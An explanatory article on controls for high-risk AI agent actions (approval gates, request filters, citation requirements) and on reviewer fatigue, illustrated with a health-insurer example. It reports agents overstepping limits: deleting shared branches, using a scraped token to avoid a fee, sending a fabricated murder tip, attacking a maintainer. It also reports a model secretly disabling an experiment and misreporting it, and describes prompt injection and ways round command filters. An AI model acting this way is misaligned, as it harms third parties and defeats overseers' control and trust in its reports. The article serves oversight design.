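# Controls on high-risk AI actions: manual review, intent filtering and required citations

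## High-risk actions and the three points at which they can be stopped

Controls on high-risk AI actions are the rules and software an organisation uses to stop an AI system before it does something seriously harmful or hard to undo. They mostly concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking steps in other software, such as paying an invoice, deleting a file, submitting a form or changing a patient's record. Organisations that use agents this way in medicine, insurance, finance, law, government and software commonly rely on three controls: a person must approve certain actions, a check rejects requests that the person asking had no right to make, and important conclusions must cite evidence.

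The need for these controls is fairly new. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up the Singapore Consensus research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, date the sharp rise in deployed agents to 2025. They write that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. Ways of governing agents are only beginning to emerge.

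### From a request to a tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some blanks. A tool for finding a customer's file might have one blank, for the customer number. The model responds to a request by writing the name of a tool and the values for its blanks. Each such instruction is called a tool call. A program around the model reads the call, runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes another call, or an answer if it has finished. One request can lead to a single call or several hundred.

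Because the model only writes the call and another program runs it, a developer can put a check in between. But the call's results arrive in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so a sentence in a web page or an attached letter can steer the model as if the user had typed it.

Take an invented case. A claims handler at a health insurer asks an agent to assess a claim for a back scan and, if the claim fails the policy, to refuse it. The policy covers such scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent might make five tool calls:

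1. open the claim file
2. fetch the patient's policy
3. search the medical record for physiotherapy
4. set the claim's status to "refused"
5. send the patient a letter

Suppose the agent misreads the record and the patient did have the six weeks. If it stops after the third call and tells the handler that the claim fails, its wrong answer can still do harm if the handler believes it. But the agent hasn't acted on that answer yet, and the handler can open the record and disagree. After the fifth call, the letter is on its way. The hospital may give the appointment to someone else, the patient may pay for the scan or go without it, and every other system that reads the claim's status treats the refusal as settled. Somebody then has to find and reverse each of these consequences, and some can't be reversed.

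A high-risk action is one that would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm if it were wrong. OpenAI used much the same two tests for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes sorting both tasks and the individual steps within them by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, buying shoes is a task, and completing the purchase is the step that needs a safeguard.

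OpenAI also ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model dates from January 2025, so its error rate is no guide to that of current models. But the reminder shows that creating a calendar entry, which looks harmless on any list of tools, can be dangerous when the entry is for a prescription rather than a dinner.

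### Where each control acts

The request filter runs first, before the agent opens anything, and checks whether the person is allowed to make the request. At the insurer, it checks whether the handler may open a particular patient's file. It might block the request if the patient lives outside the region whose claims the handler works on, or is the handler's neighbour. Calls that only read data can matter as much here as calls that change it, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person.

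After the third call, the agent concludes that the policy doesn't cover the scan because the patient hasn't had enough physiotherapy. This is a key conclusion, meaning a statement in an AI output that a decision will depend on. A citation requirement forbids anyone to issue or rely on a key conclusion without a source that supports it. Here, the agent would have to cite the policy clause that requires six weeks of physiotherapy and the entry in the medical record that shows how much the patient has had, such as a physiotherapist's letter recording four weeks.

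The review gate is between the third and fourth calls, where the system stops until an authorised person approves. A clinician looks at the proposed refusal, the clause and the letter, and signs or declines to sign. Without the signature, the claim's status doesn't change and no letter goes out. If the insurer put the gate only before the letter, the refusal would already be in the claims system by the time the clinician reviewed it, and other software could act on it.

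The three controls check who is asking, what the conclusion rests on, and whether a responsible person accepts the result. Some developers also use an action check, an automated test run just before a tool call to see whether the user authorised it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has built one for its coding agent. An insurer may have less choice over its controls than this account implies, because laws and sector rules sometimes require particular ones.

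### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Overeagerness is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

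In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will reach. For example, it might wipe a shared database because it believes the database is a test copy. The overeager agent, by contrast, knows that it is deleting shared work but assumes it has permission.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a document, web page or tool result, and an AI system treats it as an instruction. At the insurer, someone could add a line in tiny print to a referral letter, telling any AI system that reads it to approve the claim. The agent would then be following the attacker's instruction, even though the handler's request was proper.

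Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that objected to part of an experiment, secretly disabled that part and then reported a routine run. The researchers built their scenarios to find such failures, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. The paper also describes one real incident, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own is debatable, since it could equally have been overeager to get its code accepted.

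Some of the four causes are better documented than others. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, and its published examples include the deleted branches, an engineer's login token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

The list also omits the user as a source of harm. All four causes assume that the request is legitimate and that something goes wrong between the request and the tool call, which makes sense for a company thinking about programmers working on their own projects. An insurer also has to consider harmful requests from the handler. OpenAI's scheme for Operator listed the user, the model and the website as possible sources of harm, and a request filter addresses the first.

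### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an agent being tested at Anthropic sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the incidents into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was tasked with "generating and performing example tasks on ...". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, the testers had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms. On July 18 the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide that had a tip form.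 It wrote that it might know something about the case and that it remembered a person "matching the description" near the street mentioned on the page, although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the false tip until September 28, more than ten weeks later. The police learned of it on October 7 according to most press accounts, or October 8 according to Anthropic. They then found it in the site's tip records, marked as spam, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had never reached investigators. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal across all the cases it had identified, but the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model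 sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour of this kind.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. That fits some of the other incidents, such as one in which a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. It doesn't fit the tip, because no restriction stood in the way. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's interpretation that Claude was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the tip belongs with the honest mistakes, because the model treated a live police form as material for an exercise.

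The case also shows how the three controls differ. The testers were entitled to set the task, so a request filter would not have blocked it. A citation requirement would have caught the words "matching the description", for which no source existed. A review gate would have worked only if it was placed at the submit button, which required someone to have identified form submission as a high-risk action beforehand.

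### Terms for measuring a control

Any control that sorts cases can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised cases that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it stops. Suppose the insurer's staff make 1,000 requests in a week and 10 of them are unauthorised. A filter with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10% lets through two of the unauthorised requests and stops 99 of the 990 legitimate ones.

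That makes 107 stopped requests, of which eight deserved it, or about one in 13. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common harmful or unauthorised cases are among all cases, here 1%. Write b for the base rate, m for the false-negative rate and f for the false-positive rate, and the share of stops that are justified is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

With a base rate of 10% and the same filter, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 7% to 47%. So an insurer can't work out from the two error rates alone how many of the alarms its staff see will be false. Staff who find that 12 alarms in 13 are false may well start approving the flagged actions without checking them.

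Human reviewers also make mistakes, and two effects can raise their error rates. One is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. For example, a clinician with approval fatigue might catch nine of 10 wrong refusals in the first hour but only five of 10 in the last, even though the files were equally difficult. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it, because most of the actions a coding agent proposes may be worth approving.

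Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, clinicians might review 20 files on which the agent has recommended the wrong decision. If they decide 16 correctly when they cannot see the recommendation and only 11 when they can, the recommendation has caused five more errors. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first file of the morning, so a lighter workload would not necessarily prevent it.

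An organisation can check a reviewer's performance with a seeded test, which places known errors among real cases and measures whether the reviewer notices them. If the insurer adds 10 wrong refusals to a month's files and the clinician signs four of them, the gate's estimated false-negative rate is 40%, though 10 files give only a rough estimate.

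## Manual review: which actions must stop, and how the gate works

A review gate catches only the actions its rules send to it, and nobody had written a rule for the form used for the false police tip. So before an organisation builds a gate, it has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Most schemes apply the two tests that define a high-risk action, severity and reversibility. The tests can give different results for the same action. A mistaken payment to a regular supplier may be large, but the supplier will usually return it. An email to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, even if it does little harm.

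*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how to turn this sorting into rules. The gate checks each proposed action first against rules that forbid actions, which nothing overrides, and then against rules that allow them, so that routine work doesn't interrupt anybody. Actions that neither set of rules covers go to a person.

The order in which the software checks rules matters when two rules cover the same action. Suppose the insurer allows refunds under $500 and forbids payments to any account under investigation for fraud. If the software checked the allow rules first, it would send a $400 refund to such an account.

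The order of the rules also determines what happens to actions nobody anticipated. The police-tip testers listed what the agent must not do and let everything else run. Under Huang and Zhou's order, the tip would have gone to a reviewer unless someone had expressly allowed form submissions. The drawback is a long review queue in the early weeks, until the allow rules cover ordinary work. Huang and Zhou also warn that categories can be so coarse that the gate stops safe actions, or so fine that they take a lot of work to keep up to date.

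AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes similar advice for companies that build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tier | Kind of action | What the agent does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Proceeds | Drafts a note on a claim |
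| Notify | Medium risk | Proceeds, and an operator knows about it | Moves a claim to another team's queue |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Waits for a person | Refuses a claim |

The middle tier is useful only if the operator can still reverse the action after learning of it. Moving a claim between queues fits this tier because someone can move it back, but sending a letter to a patient doesn't, even if its contents are minor, because the letter can't be unsent.

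AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. Its baseline requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Only actions that read data can run without review. That exemption is too broad for an insurer, which can't take back a disclosed diagnosis. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where they could classify the harm, 17% involved a leaked secret, such as a password or access key.

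### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft stop

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had three safeguards. The model prompted the user to confirm actions such as sending an email, completing a purchase or deleting a calendar event. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The model also refused some tasks outright, including bank transactions and share trading.

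OpenAI tested the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so about one risky action in 12 would have gone ahead without it. In a test with artificial examples, the model refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI also estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92% confirmation rate, so OpenAI may have assumed that users notice every mistake when asked to confirm, which is optimistic.

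Two later versions did about as well overall. OpenAI (2025) reported a 94% confirmation rate for the Operator model of May 2025, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% for the product that followed in July, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The July model asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message, so its misses were mostly in less critical actions. However, it refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, less often than the two Operator models did (89%, against 92% and 98%).

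Watch mode has no comparable score. It can detect whether the page is open and the user is active, but not whether the user is reading.

OpenAI has since written a more detailed policy for developers who build their own agents. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide from 2026, sets three levels:

- The user must take over for the last step of a password change, and for getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall.
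- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes permissions, installs software, sends or submits anything on the user's behalf, confirms a payment or takes an action in medical care.
- The user's original request can be approval enough for logging in to a site, uploading or renaming files, or sharing specific data that the user has named.

Only the user's own instructions count as permission, not text in a web page or an attached letter, even if that text claims to override the policy. The guide also tells developers to have the agent do all the safe work first, then stop and ask just before the risky step, when the user can see exactly what is about to happen.

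Google takes a similar approach with its Gemini models. A safety system labels each proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. It covers seven categories, including payments, messages, new accounts, legal terms and changes to health, financial or government records. Developers can switch off some categories, but the model may still ask for confirmation. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to fill in a whole form and stop before the final click.

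The two companies disagree on some details. OpenAI lets the user approve a login in advance, while Google's sample instructions make the agent stop before any login. For sensitive data, OpenAI wants the agent to ask the user before typing it into a form, because it counts typing as sending. OpenAI's rule is better here, since a web page can transmit text before anyone presses "submit".

Microsoft is taking a simpler approach in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Microsoft (2026) describes a switch for each tool, still in development in September 2026, that pauses the agent whenever it calls that tool. A person can then approve the call, deny it, or approve the tool for the rest of the session. The switch works regardless of the agent's instructions, which is an advantage over relying on a model trained to ask for approval.

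### Why the tool's name is not enough

Suppose the insurer's agent has a tool called "send_payment" that takes an amount, a recipient and a bank account. It proposes two payments to the same clinic, one of $60 to an account the insurer has used for years and one of $48,000 to an account that someone added yesterday. A rule based only on the tool's name must stop both or neither. If it stops both, and the insurer makes 400 payments a day, the reviewer gets 400 requests a day, nearly all of them routine.

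A better rule checks what is in the blanks. It might require approval if the amount is over $5,000, the account is less than 30 days old or the money is going abroad. The gate should look up the account's age in the insurer's own records, not rely on what the agent reports. OpenAI's current developer guide has a small example in which an agent makes a visitor badge. The code lets the agent type into the name field only if the text is "Mira".

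An agent could avoid a threshold by splitting $48,000 into ten payments of $4,800, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or just trying to finish its task. The rule therefore needs a running total for each recipient. AWS recommends that rules also consider how often requests arrive, at what time of day and from where.

Names are least informative for general-purpose tools. Most coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent that couldn't read or delete a file with one tool did so with a shell command. Developers respond with filters that check for dangerous commands. The one in Microsoft's coding assistant for VS Code has 122 rules in 5,600 lines of code. But a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, also has to block many other ways to delete one, such as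 "unlink" or a line of Python. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command and missed its effect.

A rule that checks only a tool's name works well when every use of the tool is dangerous, as with one that permanently erases patient records. In that case, the gate doesn't need to inspect the call's arguments, and the simpler rule is harder to get wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

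An insurer can't review everything, so it needs a way to decide where review pays for itself. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. Review pays when

p × q × L > c

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is badly wrong (p = 0.001), each wrong payment costs $50,000, and the reviewer catches 90% of them. A review costs $5, for roughly five minutes of a clerk's time. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45, nine times its cost. Over 10,000 payments, the insurer would spend $50,000 on reviews and prevent nine of the ten expected wrong payments, avoiding $450,000 in losses.

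The conclusion holds even if some of these numbers are far off. With the other values unchanged, a reviewer who caught only one wrong payment in ten would still prevent $5 of harm per review, enough to cover its cost. But the conclusion depends on the size of the payment. If the loss is $200, a review prevents 18 cents of harm and costs $5. Delay can also matter as much as the clerk's wages. If holding up a payment costs the insurer another $40, the total cost cancels the whole $45 benefit.

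To account for reversibility, L should be the loss that remains after everything that can be undone has been undone. It should also include other people's losses. A wrong refusal may save the insurer money while the patient goes without a scan, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will review too few refusals.

The error rate, p, is the hardest number to estimate. In this example, review is worth its cost if more than about one payment in 9,000 is wrong. When a kind of action has gone right n times in a row, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n. The insurer would therefore need about 27,000 correct payments in a row before it could drop the review with that much confidence, so a month without an error is very weak evidence.

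The formula also treats q as fixed, but q changes if approval fatigue sets in. An extra review of a harmless action can therefore make other reviews worse.

### Who decides what is risky?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied similar reasoning to coding agents. Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that such an agent might propose, mostly difficult ones. They included installing a software package, deploying to a test server and a delete command disguised in code. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and then gave each possible decision a cost:

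| Turan's label | Let it run | Send it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

An automated guard scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a small Claude model for the rest. Turan found that the cut-off score with the lowest total cost sent almost every action to a person. The guard had to stop nearly every safe action to catch all the dangerous ones.

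The table largely explains this. If an action is either safe or belongs in the bottom row, sending it to a person carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, while letting it run carries a penalty of 50 if it is dangerous. The guard should therefore let it run only if the chance of danger is below 2%, and on hard cases it was rarely that sure. A stronger model could safely let through only a small fraction. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio than 50 to 1 would change the result. The table also assumes that the person always decides correctly, so this part of the study measures how often a guard would need help but not how good the help would be.

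Turan's labels are one person's judgement, and others might draw the lines elsewhere. To estimate how far, Turan had three raters label the same 125 actions and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for luck. If P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and E is the share that would agree by chance, then

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Turan's raters had a kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. For example, if chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would mean the raters agreed 71% of the time.

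However, the raters were three characters played by an AI model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Since Turan asked for characters with different attitudes to risk, some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

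It does show that the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on how much risk the judge will accept. An insurer that asks a model "is this risky?" leaves the model to decide how much risk is acceptable. The insurer is better off deciding this itself and writing it down as rules about amounts, recipients and types of record.

### From pause to log

Once the rules send an action to a person, the gate has to hold it. When the agent decides to refuse the back scan, for example, it writes a call that would set the claim's status to "refused". The gate intercepts the call and saves it with whatever the agent needs to resume. The wait may last minutes or days, so the gate can't depend on a program running the whole time. In one design from AWS, the workflow issues a token, a code that stands for the paused task, and waits until an approval application returns the token with a decision. Cloudflare's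 guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes pauses that can last for months.

The reviewer then needs to see the exact call and what it would do. Cloudflare advises developers to show every argument, meaning each value the agent has filled in. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the deciding facts at the top so the reviewer doesn't have to search through logs. These details are easy to get wrong. For example, Cloudflare's sample code for an expense approval uses zero as a placeholder for the amount, so a developer who copied it unchanged would show the reviewer "$0" in large type above a line with the real figure.

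The gate must also verify who is answering. In the same sample, the approve button always sends the name "admin", so the log would credit every approval to that name. A real gate takes the reviewer's identity from the login and checks that they may approve this kind of action. For some decisions, it should also check that the reviewer isn't the person who made the request. Microsoft has a preview feature that sends an agent's questions to a reviewer the organisation has named in advance. Some actions need approval from two people, as EU law requires for certain systems, and the gate must then reject a second approval from the same person.

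An approval should cover only the call that the reviewer saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a $60 payment and then change the amount. The gate can prevent this by running its own saved copy of the call and ignoring any new version from the agent. Circumstances can also change before the call runs. A sample program from OpenAI checks a click before allowing it and again just before carrying it out, because the page may have moved and put a different button under the pointer. The equivalent at the insurer is to check that nobody has added a physiotherapy record since the clinician opened the file.

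The reviewer can approve, reject or edit the agent's call. Editing saves time when only one value is wrong, but the edited call should go through the rules again. Otherwise a reviewer with a $500 limit could approve a $400 call and then change the amount to $40,000. A rejection should include an instruction to stop, because an agent told only that one call was rejected may try to get the same result another way.

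Many products add a fourth choice, approving similar actions in advance, as with Microsoft's "approve for the session". AWS accepts advance approvals for routine work if each is revocable and limited to a particular command, set of values or resource. It advises against approving a whole type of operation, because that removes human oversight from every action of that type.

If nobody answers, the gate should time out without running the action. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If a proposed refusal times out at the insurer, the claim must stay open. Otherwise, a patient could be wrongly refused because the reviewer was busy. The timeout should also pass the file to another clinician, because the patient is still waiting.

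An approved action must run exactly once. If the connection fails just after a payment goes out, a simple program may try again and pay twice. Cloudflare's system keeps a log of finished calls. When it restarts the agent's code after an approval, it reads the earlier results from the log, carries out only the approved call and continues from there.

Finally, the gate records the call, the decision, the reviewer's name and the times of the request and the answer. AWS recommends checking these records for signs of reviewer fatigue. A two-second approval of a ten-page file would be one such sign. The log should also include what happened after the decision, because an agent may report sending a letter that never went out.

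### Why the gate must sit outside the model

Operator's confirmations depended on the model, which had learned in training when to ask. If it didn't recognise an action as risky, or mistook an instruction on a web page for the user's, it didn't ask. Written instructions also depend on the model. In 56 of the 290 reports, an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the rule, and one agent wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 reports, the instruction had been lost. When a session grows long, the software around the model shortens the earlier text and can remove a sentence such as "never delete anything without asking". Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve that, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has.

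A separate program applies its rules every time, regardless of any hidden sentence in a referral letter, provided it doesn't rely on a language model that reads the letter. AWS therefore recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on what needs approval, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. OpenAI likewise tells developers who connect their own tools to enforce permissions in the code that carries out the action.

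Even then, an agent may be able to go around the gate. Turan describes arrangements of increasing strength. In the weakest, the agent is configured to ask a separate guard program before acting, but nothing stops it from acting without asking. In a stronger one, every call to the agent's tools passes through a gateway. In the strongest, the agent has no direct access to files, networks or live systems, so it can act only through the guard. At the insurer, this means that the gate, not the agent, holds the password for the claims system and uses it only after a clinician has signed.

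A warning from the model's supplier does not stop an action by itself. Google's system can label an action as needing confirmation, but the developer's own program has to pause and ask the user. In Google's sample code, the function that should do this is a placeholder that prints the warning and then returns "CONTINUE". If the developer forgot to replace it, the system would approve every risky action and report to Google that the user had agreed.

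### Prompts that show commands but not consequences

Manual review fails if the reviewer can't tell what the action will do, even when nobody can bypass the gate. Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mainly from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. Of these, 158 describe real damage, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without showing harm. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could judge recovery, the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable.

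User review played a part in 105 reports. In 31 of those, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. In one, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it with a tool called "sed" and searched for both the old and new words. It also offered to stop asking about edits of that kind. The prompt could have shown the effect, one changed word, in a single line. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever the file setup.py contains.

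Automatic approval was a more common problem than unreadable prompts. In 80 reports, the action ran under automatic approval, often because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. The two problems are connected, since people have little reason to keep reading uninformative prompts. The counts don't measure how often either problem occurs, because people post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports were drawn from.

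Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, which lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files. Changes stay provisional until the user has seen a list of what the agent added, altered and deleted, and has accepted or discarded them. The system asks the user before letting the agent read sensitive files, because reading alone can do harm. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts (99%) and interrupted the user less.

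This lets a reviewer answer one question about results instead of many about commands, and it suits any action that software can hold back. The insurer could prepare a refusal and its letter, then release both only after approval. The method can't help once something has been sent, because nobody can send a payment provisionally.

### The insurer's approval screen

The clinician who reviews the back-scan refusal might see this:

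```
Claims assistant needs your approval

  Tool:    update_claim
  Input:   {"id": "C-20881", "st": "R2", "ntf": true}
  Reason:  Claim does not meet policy criteria.

  APPROVE     APPROVE FOR THIS SESSION     DENY
```

Everything on this screen is accurate, but it doesn't explain that "R2" is an internal code for a refusal or that "ntf" sends the letter. The reason given is the agent's own conclusion, with no evidence a clinician could check. The middle button would let the agent refuse all other claims that day without review.

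The same call could look like this:

```
REFUSE a back scan for Maria Alvarez?    Claim C-20881, $1,150

IF YOU APPROVE
  The claim changes from "open" to "refused".
  This letter goes to the patient today.            > read letter
  The hospital may give away her 14 October appointment.
  You can reopen the claim, but you can't recall the letter.

THE AGENT'S EVIDENCE
  Policy, clause 7.2: six weeks of physiotherapy    > open clause
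  Physiotherapist, 3 September: four weeks done     > open letter

OTHER PHYSIOTHERAPY ENTRIES (from the medical record)
  10 September: weekly session attended
  17 September: weekly session attended

Requested by:  J. Osei, claims handler
Reviewer:      Dr L. Brandt
Expires:       9 October, 17:00. The claim then stays open
               and goes to the duty clinician.

  REFUSE CLAIM AND SEND LETTER     EDIT     REJECT, WITH REASON
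```

The two dated entries are the most useful lines. A database search produces them, so they appear whether or not the agent would have included them. The physiotherapist's letter records four weeks of physiotherapy, and the sessions on 10 and 17 September bring the total to six. Dr Brandt can therefore see, without opening any documents, that the patient qualifies for the scan.

One approval covers both the status change and the letter. OpenAI recommends grouping risky steps this way when they are all about to happen and the reviewer can see each one, but not when later steps are still unclear. The main button is labelled "refuse claim and send letter" because a tired clinician is more likely to press a button marked "approve" without thinking about what it does.

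The second screen takes longer to read, which raises c, and someone has to write the database search for each type of claim. The screen also can't show records the insurer doesn't have. If the patient had the last two sessions at a private clinic that never sent its records, the section for other entries would be empty and the refusal would look sound.

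## What human reviewers catch, and what workload does to them

The clearer approval screen shows Dr Brandt the two missing physiotherapy sessions, but the refusal still goes out if Dr Brandt signs without reading about them. Researchers have measured how often reviewers in software and medicine miss serious errors, and they miss them often enough to change which reviews are worth doing.

### A dangerous command in a routine session

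Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that was in effect a seeded test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with an agent in a custom-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

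Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command and the rest approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated action check, blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers stopped.

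The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if the test environment had been wiped. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and the planted command was obviously dangerous, while many real ones look as harmless as "python3 setup.py". So 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary work, but it's hard to believe that owning the code would by itself raise it anywhere near 90%.

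The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. People who approve everything instantly may get through 50 prompts sooner than people who read them, in which case part of the fall reflects which people were tested late.

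Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

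Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers did.

### Habituation in everyday use

People respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and it is one of the causes of approval fatigue. Anthropic's usage data fit the pattern. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

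The gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that people read a question when it seems worth reading. A user may reject a sound plan because they would rather do the work another way, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

The clearer evidence is that many users have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything.

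Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Several interviewees described habituation without using the word. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work and planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it if it ran.

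In the survey, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The answers were self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers found through contacts and social media. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher, because people who have stopped noticing prompts may not realize it.

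Among respondents, 77% also said they check more carefully when a request would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The command planted in Anthropic's trial was the kind of request that should prompt a closer check. If the testers had similar habits, most of them failed to notice that the command called for one.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than the user's preferences. A product that learns from past approvals could then mistake 50 careless clicks for a preference and keep acting on it.

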